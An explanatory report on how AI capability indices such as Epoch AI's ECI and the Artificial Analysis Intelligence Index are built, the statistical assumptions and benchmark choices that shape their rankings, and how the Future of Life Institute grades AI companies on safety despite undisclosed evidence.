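Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7, have nearly the same interval, but that overlap doesn't mean the two are equally likely to be the better model. Some errors, including those from the anchors, move both scores up or down together, so judging which model is better requires an interval for the difference between their scores.

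A more serious limitation is that all the plausible solutions share the same assumptions. Each gives every model a single ability, uses the same type of curve for every benchmark and relies on the same benchmarks. The interval shows how precisely the scores determine C if these assumptions are right, but it doesn't account for the possibility that they are wrong.

An index builder can include some of that doubt in the index's intervals. In April 2026 Anthropic published its own version of the index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. To get its intervals, the company refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The company still named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could emphasise different strengths. Refitting with subsets of existing benchmarks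 also can't show how the results would change if someone added a kind of test that doesn't exist yet.

### Whether ten points are always the same amount

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects in *General capability* (2026) that the steps are equal only because of the curve Epoch AI assumes.

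With the logistic curve in the formula, improving from 50% to 95.3% on a benchmark requires the same increase in ability as improving from 95.3% to 99.75%. A statistician could reasonably use the cumulative form of the bell curve instead, which looks very similar, but the second improvement would then require about a third less of an increase than the first.

Lewis considers the choice between such curves fairly minor because it would hardly change the broad picture. He is more concerned that the index assumes the same type of curve for every benchmark. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models, and we could stretch the scale in any way that kept this order and fit the scores equally well.

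A ten-point gain on the ECI also represents a different improvement on each test. It multiplies the odds of success (the expected score divided by the gap between that score and 100%) by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. If all benchmarks had the same slope, the multiple would be the same on every test, and equal steps on the index would have an exact meaning. But even then, Lewis argues, the steps would measure success at answering benchmark questions, which need not rise evenly with the ability people care about.

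Another measure of the same progress can show very different gaps between models. Lewis cites METR time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, this one upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in computing combined. On the ECI it was about 5 points, from 150 to 155, or a quarter of the distance between the two anchors. The models are in the same order on both scales, but a claim that progress has doubled in speed may be true on only one of them.

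### One ability or several

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding. People's scores on different mental tests are also correlated, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, to explain why.

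Some of the agreement between benchmarks reflects the passage of time. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly in a group that includes both toddlers and teenagers. Finding out whether there is more than one ability requires examining the variation that remains after removing the general trend.

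Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to infer a general ability from benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance and had a positive weight for every benchmark listed in the paper, as would be expected if it reflected a general ability. The second was borderline when compared with components from random data, and the others looked like noise.

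The second component was high for models that were good at using computers and completing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five all came from OpenAI, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". The data had many gaps, which the analysis filled with results from the five most similar models. This probably makes the patterns look tidier than they are.

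Later results suggest that the dimension is real but changes as companies change their priorities. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks than their general ECI implied, but the shortfall in maths shrank to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Even a strong general factor doesn't show that models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where improving that ability improves everything, with a "contingent" one, where abilities are unrelated but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both, but in the contingent world the index would fail for a model whose developer had stopped working on some of the abilities. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent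 world.

An invented example shows what we can miss by inferring a single ability. Every existing benchmark depends equally on coding and vision. The expected score on each follows the usual curve with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, but the average of the two abilities replaces C. The new benchmark has the same difficulty and slope but depends only on vision.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
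| Coding ability | 2 | 0 |
| Visual ability | 0 | 2 |
| Expected score on each existing benchmark | 50% | 50% |
| Expected score on the new benchmark | 27% | 73% |

The index would give both models the same ability and so predict the same score for both on the new benchmark. Adding another hundred benchmarks of the existing kind would narrow the intervals without improving this prediction. Readers could then take the narrow intervals as a sign that the prediction was reliable when it was badly wrong.

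### Four abilities, with people on the scale

In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI published a version of its formula with four abilities, after finding that a single ability could not describe people and models together. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. Under Epoch AI's formula, whoever has the higher ability score, C, should do better on every benchmark, so it cannot fit both results.

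Their formula replaces the single ability with a weighted sum:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − d)))

Here g is the score a test-taker would get by guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and each benchmark has its own weight for each of the four abilities.

The data were too sparse to determine all these numbers. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six for each test-taker, and repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the one before. With both assumptions, the runs agreed on the four abilities, which the researchers called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and legacy question answering.

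In most of the ten runs, the best models ranked above every group of people on science, roughly level with skilled generalists on agentic work, and between average people and experts on abstract puzzles. The comparison meant little for the fourth ability, because nobody had run those older tests on the newest models. The other four runs placed the groups of people differently, with the best models still below the average person on abstract puzzles. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well, so an interval based on only one set would have been too narrow.

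The four-ability version also predicted scores left out of the fit far better than a one-ability version did. But the comparison included people, whose strengths and weaknesses differ greatly from those of models, so it does not show that four abilities are needed to describe models alone. This weakens the result as evidence against the ECI.

Because the formula adds the abilities up, a high level of one ability can still make up for a low level of another within a single benchmark. The researchers also tried a version in which success required all the abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

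### Predictions outside the index

An index that simplifies too much can still be useful if it predicts well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predicted scores accounted for an average of 81% of the variance in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. That is a good fit, but the researchers had already used the actual scores to estimate the models' abilities.

METR's time horizons provide a stricter test because they are not among the inputs. The researchers fit the relationship between ability and horizon on about 60% of the models with known horizons, then checked it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that the index captures something beyond its own benchmarks. However, ability and horizon have both risen steadily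 over the years, so release dates alone would probably predict horizons fairly well too.

Linking easy and hard benchmarks also lets the index cover a wider range of ability than a single test can. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The index can still place all four on one scale.

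Putting many benchmarks on one scale makes longer trends visible. On the paper's original scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the trend to October 2028 gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The interval for the horizon is wide because horizons grow exponentially with ability. The highest rate is only 1.5 times the lowest, but after three years the horizons differ by a factor of about 11. Even this range assumes that the trend stays linear. The researchers found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

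### Detecting an acceleration

By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models were gaining 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best models of the older type. Lewis suggests the benchmarks could have caused part of this difference. Many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the models that were good at them. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones.

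Epoch AI had looked for the same acceleration in other measures, and found it in a group of maths benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML. Lewis thinks this also fits his explanation, because METR's time-horizon measure joins a set of short tasks to a set of longer ones, while WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope. He calls his evidence "far from conclusive", which is fair. Reasoning models may well have sped up progress, but the size of the speed-up, a factor of more than two, depends on the scale.

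AI progress might speed up if AI systems did much of the research on their successors, so it matters how quickly a speed-up can be detected. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. With moderate noise, its method detected the change within two to three months. But in simulations with no speed-up, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If real doublings happened in one of every ten periods that an analyst watched, and the method caught all of them, only about 23% of its alarms would be real.

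The researchers then applied the method to real data and found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just under the twofold increase they had set as their threshold. The change came about five months before the first reasoning models.

Anthropic now uses a similar method to assess new models. Its version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In the Mythos Preview system card, the company compared the rate of progress before and after three possible turning points. Progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast afterwards, depending on the turning point, and the company said that the trend had bent upwards. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score has a wide uncertainty interval. Anthropic published the scores only in a chart, so *Predicting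 Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off that chart.

The index couldn't show what had caused the bend, so Anthropic interviewed the people who had made the advances, and they said the AI models of the time had helped little. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of research, partly because experiments also need computing power. It concluded that AI had not doubled the speed of progress. The interviews are the most direct evidence for this, but Anthropic acknowledges that they are also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the details are confidential.

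Six months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on that model, also found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it.

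## How the choice of benchmarks and rivals changes the ranking

Anthropic said that the choice of benchmarks was the largest source of uncertainty in its own capabilities index. Simpler indices depend on that choice at least as much, and in some of them, which of two models ranks higher also depends on which other models are included.

### Rivals that change the order

Suppose a leaderboard sorts models by their average rank on three tests. Model X beats model Y on the first two tests and loses to it on the third, so X leads with an average rank of 4/3 against 5/3. Two new models, Z and W, are then added, and both rank below X and Y on the first two tests but between Y and X on the third. X's average rank worsens to 2 while Y's stays at 5/3, so Y now leads.

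| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average rank before | Average rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1st | 1st | 2nd, then 4th | 4/3 | 2 |
| Y | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Z | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | – | 8/3 |
| W | 4th | 4th | 3rd | – | 11/3 |

Y now leads because rivals were added, although neither X nor Y has changed. When only two models were ranked, losing the third test put X one place behind Y. Now it puts X three places behind, because an average of ranks measures the gap between two models by the number of rivals between them. A company could exploit this by entering extra models that score between its own and a competitor's.

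In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such flips in results from HELM, an evaluation suite that records speed and answer length as well as accuracy. On questions about world history, they ranked 15 models by the average of their ranks on these three measures. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude dropped to fifth and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth. They found such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects.

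In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer rule of the same type can remove every such problem. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem covers rules that use only the order of the models on each test, with at least three models and two tests. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of test results.
- If every test puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
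- No single test always decides the outcome.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests order those two models. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Average rank meets the first three conditions but not the last. Majority rule, which ranks A above B if A wins on more tests, meets the last but not the first. On logic questions in the HELM data, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model beat one of the others and lost to the other, so majority rule gives no winner.

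The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because its first condition requires a ranking for every possible set of results, and real results often follow a pattern. Suppose larger models are more accurate but slower. If the models are lined up by size, each measure has a single best point and gets steadily worse on either side of it. With this pattern, majority rule avoids circles, and irrelevant rivals don't affect the ranking. Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them the pattern held in all 57 subjects. A builder could therefore often use majority rule safely, but would have to check for the pattern first.

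### What an average of scores assumes

Most of the capability indices in earlier sections average scores rather than ranks. A plain average gives a model the same total whichever other models are in the table, and it never produces a circular ranking. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses the size of each gap, which the theorem leaves out. But using gap sizes helps only if a gap of ten points is worth the same on every test.

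Suppose model X beats model Y by 5 points on each of two tests and loses by 12 on a third. Y's average is 0.7 points higher. Now replace half of the third test's answer key with random answers. Both models do equally badly on that half, so Y still wins the test, but by only 6 points. X's average is now 1.3 points higher. The ranking changed only because the third test became a noisier measure of the same skill.

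Irrelevant rivals can also affect the ranking through the scale. Min-max normalisation takes its end points from the worst and best scores in the data. If scores on a test run from 40 to 90, a gap of 10 points counts as 0.2. If a new model scores 0, the range becomes 0 to 90 and the same gap counts as 0.11, so the test matters less when comparing the leaders. Elo ratings carry a similar risk because they are calculated from contests between models. Artificial Analysis reduces this risk by freezing each model's rating on AA-Briefcase when the model joins and by converting ratings to index points on a fixed range. New models then can't change old scores, though models that joined months apart may have faced different opponents.

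### Variety and stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how much changes that should not matter could alter existing rankings. They studied seven suites that average scores and eleven that use win rates, which give the same order as average ranks. For the suites that average scores, they searched for the share of random answers in each test's answer key that would change the ranking most. For the suites that use win rates, they started with the top fifth of the models and searched for the remaining models whose addition would reorder that top fifth most.

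They also measured each suite's diversity, meaning how much the order of the models varies from test to test. On their scale, 0 means that the order is the same on every test and 1 means that the orders are random.

| Suite | Diversity | Share of model pairs that could switch order | Largest move, as a share of the table's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
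| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

In suites that average scores, the correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that could switch order was 0.96. In suites that use win rates, it was 0.61, but in more than half of those suites some model could move by at least half the length of the ranking.

These are worst cases, since an adversary chose the changes and could randomise up to 99% of a test's answers. With at least half of every answer key intact, 13% of the pairs in OpenLLM could still switch. The models are also long out of date. The trade-off surely remains, because changing the weights in an average can alter the ranking only if the tests order the models differently. A builder can always get a stable ranking by dropping the tests that disagree, but the index will then measure less, so stability is weak evidence that an index is good.

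### Counting the same test twice

A builder can also change a ranking by listing one test several times under different names. If X beats Y on two tests out of three, adding two more versions of the third test puts Y ahead by three to two. This can happen unintentionally, because popular subjects such as coding and mathematics attract many benchmarks.

The obvious remedy is to make similar tests share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) describes what a sensible rule for this should do. The builder first places the tests in a space where distance represents how much they differ. Every test should get some weight, and near-copies should get similar weights. A small change to a test should change its weight only a little, and adding a near-copy should reduce the weight only of tests close to it.

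Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a natural stronger condition, that a group of near-copies always has exactly the weight a single test in its place would have, can make the weights depend heavily on tiny differences between tests. Suppose one test is far from three others that are close together. The distant test gets 1/2 and the group shares the other 1/2. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, they count as one test, and the weights within the group are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. If all three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. As the group shrinks, these two arrangements become almost identical, but their weights stay different, and the first still gives one test twice the weight of each of its near-copies. The weaker conditions avoid this problem, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that rules meeting them exist whenever the tests are points in ordinary geometric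 space.

Methods that rely on a distance between benchmarks leave the builder to choose that distance, which revives much of the old argument about weights. Two coding tests may look like copies to someone who compares topics but not to someone who compares scores. Even a high correlation between their scores would not establish that they are copies, as with the OECD's indicators of e-business readiness.

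Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tried weight-sharing on real data. They collected 5,371 scores that AI developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which fills only 10.3% of the table. Like Epoch AI, they fitted a curve for each benchmark to put all the scores on one scale of ability. They then had a language model turn a short description of each benchmark into a point in space, and gave less weight to benchmarks in crowded areas:

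crowding of benchmark i = sum over all benchmarks j of exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²)

weight of benchmark i = 1 / crowding of benchmark i

Here d is the distance between two descriptions, and h sets how close two benchmarks must be to count as neighbours. A benchmark is at distance 0 from itself, so a benchmark without neighbours has a crowding of 1 and a weight of 1. Five identical listings each have a crowding of 5 and a weight of 1/5, so together they count as one benchmark.

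Lin and Lin tested the method with eight benchmarks, one at a time, by adding four exact copies of the benchmark and ranking the models again. Ideally, the copies would not change any model's rank.

| Method | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| Plain average of standardised scores | 5.9 places |
| Fitted curves, equal weights | 1.95 places |
| Fitted curves, weight-sharing | 0.63 places |

This is a large improvement, though one model still moved 44 places in the worst case. When the copies had reworded descriptions, the average change was 0.96 places.

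The benefit of weight-sharing can reverse when models have scores on different tests. Lin and Lin repeated the experiment with copies that had scores for only a quarter of the models scored on the original. The average change in rank was 0.76 places with weight-sharing and 0.68 without it. Weight-sharing gives the original and its four copies a weight of 1/5 each, so the test gets its full weight of 1 for a model with all five scores. For a model with a score only on the original, the test gets a weight of 1/5, and the model's other results count for too much. Such gaps are normal. Among pairs of benchmarks with the most similar descriptions, typically only about 36% of the models with a score on one also had a score on the other.

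The remedy is to calculate the weights separately for each model, using the tests reported for it. Doing so reduced the change at one-quarter coverage to 0.15 places and beat equal weights in all 88 scenarios that Lin and Lin tried with the fitted curves.

However, weight-sharing did no better than equal weights when Lin and Lin used it to predict the order of models on benchmarks they had held back. Using more benchmarks did improve the predictions. The average rank correlation with the held-back results rose from 0.80 with ten benchmarks, taken from an old version of the Artificial Analysis index, to 0.84 with the full pool. In a stricter check that excluded benchmarks whose test settings differed between developers, the gain was smaller and could have been chance. In separate tests, Lin and Lin also found no clear sign that benchmarks with similar descriptions shared more of their errors.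 Weight-sharing is therefore a good defence against repeated listings, but similar descriptions are not enough to show that two tests are redundant.

### Equal totals, different profiles

The choice of tests would matter less if models with the same total score also scored similarly on each subject. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examines this by comparing 15 openly available models on about 33,000 English questions from BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in which a classifier labelled most questions by subject and skill. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by no more than 5 points, the median gap in overall accuracy was 1.24 points. The median gap by subject, averaged over the subjects regardless of which model was ahead, was 4.70 points.

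Leads in different subjects cancel out in the total, so the gap between two models' total scores can be smaller than the gaps between their subject scores. If the questions are spread fairly evenly over the six broad subjects, chance explains little of this difference, because two identical models would typically show a gap of less than a point. In 31 of the 105 pairs (29.5%), the model that was better at science was worse at art and sports.

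The mix of questions also varies between tests with similar aims. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, while 76% of the questions in its Korean counterpart are about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model's lower score on the Korean test may therefore reflect weaker Korean or weaker knowledge of these subjects. On the paper's test for an English legal chatbot, the model that had come second on a general mix of questions came first. All 15 models tested are small or old by current standards, so the exact gaps may differ for today's leading models.

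Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, looked for the same problem inside single benchmarks. For each of 36 models, they sorted the questions in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into groups that the model handles in similar ways. Their Harmony measure describes how evenly the model's performance is spread over these groups. When they removed overly similar questions to make the benchmarks more even, accuracy changed substantially on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, but stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A model's score on PubMedQA thus depends partly on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

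Harmony is also a single number, so it can hide uneven performance across a benchmark. Its formula gives the maximum score of 1 to a model with 90% accuracy on one half of a benchmark and 50% on the other, because both halves are equally far from the average of 70%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues reasonably offer it as a compact warning sign, but a reader would learn more from the accuracies themselves.

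### One index in 2026

Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index several times in 2026, and the scores of models that stayed the same show the effect of those changes.

| Version | Date | Tests removed | Tests added or replaced by new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 | 16 June | IFBench | New versions of Terminal-Bench, τ²-Bench and GDPval-AA |
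| 4.1.1 | 6 August | None | New grading models, corrected τ³-Bench |
| 4.2 | 4 September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | 7 September | τ³-Bench | AutomationBench-AA, new version of Terminal-Bench |
| 5.0 | 27 October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, new versions of Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience and CritPt |

By the end of October, six of the ten tests in version 4.0 had been removed and the other four had been updated. The current version, 5.0.1, has the same nine tests as 5.0.

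The January change had the most visible effect on the scores. Aigazine, a news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had tied at 73 under version 3.0. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows GPT-5.2 in first place under version 4.0 with a score of 51. Anyone who compared the two scores without checking the version would have thought the best model had become much worse.

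A uniform drop would do no harm to the ranking, but the drops are not uniform. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) preserves the scores of 7 June, nine days before Artificial Analysis announced version 4.1:

| Model | 7 June | 16 June (version 4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 |
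| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

Assuming both lists use the same settings for each model, the two leaders each lost about 5 points, while Gemini lost 11 and MiMo almost 12. Gemini fell from 3 points behind GPT-5.5 to 9 behind, and DeepSeek went from 2 points below MiMo to 2 above. Artificial Analysis had also shifted the weights towards tests of agents, so the effect of the new weights can't be separated from that of the new tests using the scores alone.

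Version 4.1.1 kept the same set of tests and mainly replaced the AI models that grade the answers. Artificial Analysis reports that most models' scores changed by less than a point, with a largest change of 2.7 points, and that the ranking stayed largely the same. So replacing the graders had much less effect than June's changes to the tests and weights.

The October change widened some gaps much more than others. According to Artificial Analysis, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, one published for anyone to run, grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. The gap between the lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 points to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 20 to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the new version had only stretched the scale, all three gaps would have grown by the same factor. They grew by factors of about 4, 2 and 1.5, so the new tests must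 also reward different abilities.

The order near the top changed as well. On 28 September, under version 4.3, Artificial Analysis announced that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached second place. In version 5, GPT-6 Astra, which came out before Sonnet 5.5, is second and Sonnet 5.5 is outside the top three. Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader at the launch, came first on three of the nine evaluations, and five other models led the other six. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind overall but led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a buyer who needs help with command-line work might well prefer it.

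Artificial Analysis has good reason to replace saturated tests. If all the leading models score between 95% and 97% on a test with a weight of 10%, the test can separate them by at most 0.2 index points. VentureBeat described tests as becoming obsolete almost as quickly as models improve, and the list of removals supports this. Developers have also had more time to train on the questions in old public tests. The share of the index that relies on private questions or answers rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5. This makes cheating harder, but outsiders can no longer check all the questions.

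Artificial Analysis also says it held back updates before version 4.2 to keep the index stable during major launches. It applies each new version to all published scores, so all models in a table are scored on the same tests. An index that never changed would be more stable, but by now it would barely distinguish the best models.

However, whether a test is saturated depends on the models being compared. A test that is too easy for the leading models may still separate small models well, and its replacement may be too hard for those small models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored under 10%. Replacing easy tests with hard ones therefore makes an index more precise for the strongest models and less precise for weaker ones. That suits a reader who wants to know which company is ahead, but not someone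 choosing a cheap model for simple work.

It also makes the index unsuitable for measuring progress across versions. A rise from 51 to 58 between January and October would greatly understate how much models improved, because the tests also became harder. With version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale.

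## Safety grades when much of the evidence is undisclosed

Artificial Analysis can usually find out how well a model does on a new test by running the test. People who grade companies on safety depend much more on what the companies publish, so they often have to score practices they know nothing about.

### One missing value

Suppose a safety index averages four indicators, each scored from 0 to 100. A company scores 90, 80 and 76 on three of them and discloses nothing about the fourth. Its rival discloses information on all four and averages 70.

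| Treatment of the missing value | Company's score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 61.5 | The company is as bad as possible at whatever it doesn't disclose |
| Fill in the average of other companies, say 40 | 71.5 | The company is typical on this indicator |
| Fill in the company's own average | 82 | The company is as good at what it hides as at what it shows |
| Leave it open | 61.5 to 86.5 | The value lies between 0 and 100 |

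The company is behind its rival in the first row and ahead in the next two. It is actually ahead if the hidden value is above 34, which no formula can determine.

Filling in a missing score with the company's own average would be reasonable if companies left information out at random. If they leave out whatever embarrasses them, the average is a poor guess and rewards the omission. If the hidden value were 34, for example, the company would get 70 by disclosing it and 82 by withholding it.

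The last row follows the economist Charles Manski, who has worked since the late 1980s on what incomplete data can show without strong assumptions. His bounds for an average are:

lower bound = p × (average of the known values) + (1 − p) × (lowest possible value)

upper bound = p × (average of the known values) + (1 − p) × (highest possible value)

Here p is the share of the total weight for which the values are known. In the example p is 0.75, so the range runs from 0.75 × 82 = 61.5 to 86.5. A confidence interval shrinks as the sample grows, but the width of this range depends only on how much is missing, so measuring the three known indicators more precisely would not narrow it.

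Extra assumptions narrow the range. Someone who thinks companies hide their weak points could cap the missing value at the company's own average, which lowers the top of the range to 82. If a law guaranteed that every company scored at least 40 on the fourth indicator, the bottom would rise to 71.5, and the company would be ahead of its rival whatever its undisclosed score was. Manski advises adding assumptions one at a time and showing what each contributes, because a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

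He calls the opposite habit "incredible certitude", meaning exact conclusions that rest on assumptions with little support. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 forecast, given without a range, that health reform would cut US deficits by $138 billion over ten years. A safety score of 82 for the company above would be a smaller example.

### Nine companies and five survey responses

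For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June and emailed a 35-question survey to the nine companies. Its staff sorted the results into grading sheets. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew about, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

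| Company | Average | Overall grade | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
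| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

The letter grades in the table appear to be rounded down. A B- is worth 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 becomes a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic a B- and leave Mistral as the only company with an F. Two of the institute's headline findings, that no company scored above a C+ and that three companies failed, therefore depend on the rounding. The report is also inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, which is a C in the tables and a C+ in the text.

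The domains count equally, so the four indicators of existential safety together have as much weight as the ten on information sharing. Anthropic got a D+ in existential safety, where reviewers found that even the leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy", but this counts for only a sixth of its overall grade, a C+. If that domain counted for half, Anthropic's overall grade would be a C.

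One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, a full mark instead of a zero on this indicator would raise the overall average by about 0.07. That is several times the gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

The five companies that answered took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given reviewers more to reward, and the grades alone can't separate these explanations. xAI's drop in the ranking doesn't settle the question either. It answered the survey for the previous edition, when Fortune (2025) listed it fourth, but did not answer in 2026 and fell to seventh. In the meantime, however, reviewers had also found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment and criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model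 to make sexual images of minors.

A company can lose marks twice for not disclosing the same policy. The institute has one indicator for how openly a company publishes its whistleblowing policy and another for the policy's quality. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs. A company with an excellent unpublished policy would do badly on the first indicator, and unless it described the policy in the survey, reviewers would have nothing to judge for the second.

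The institute lists among its limitations that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. It also can't check most of their claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It leaves out some practices because they are too secret, such as how much companies invest in protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Dropping an indicator for every company treats them alike, but readers will learn little from the grade about protection against theft.

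Manski's bounds would be very wide for the companies with the lowest grades. Suppose half the evidence about a company were undisclosed and reviewers, counting that half as zero, gave it an average of 0.87. The true average could then be anything from 0.87 to 3.02, or from a D- to a B. Few people would believe it was near the top of that range, but ruling that out would require some further fact.

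Reviewers can infer a few undisclosed practices of Chinese companies from the law. The institute gives them notes on Chinese regulation, because companies there may make fewer voluntary commitments when the government sets expectations in other ways. Chinese rules already require labels on AI-generated content, so a reviewer could reasonably score a company's watermarking above zero even if the company had published nothing about it. Reviewers can't make similar inferences about the most serious dangers, since the institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address the risks of the most advanced AI.

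### Disagreement behind an average

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. A domain grade of C could come from four reviewers who all gave a C, or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F, in which case none of them thinks the company deserves a C.

Reviewers split at least once over missing evidence. On governance at the lower-ranked companies, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. If one reviewer gives an F for the lack of information and another gives a C for the lack of reported scandals, their average is a D, the same grade two reviewers might give a company after reading extensive evidence of poor governance.

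Small differences between companies would be fragile even if the reviewers broadly agreed. If one of five reviewers in a domain raises a company's grade by a single step, say from D to D+, the company's overall average goes up by 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

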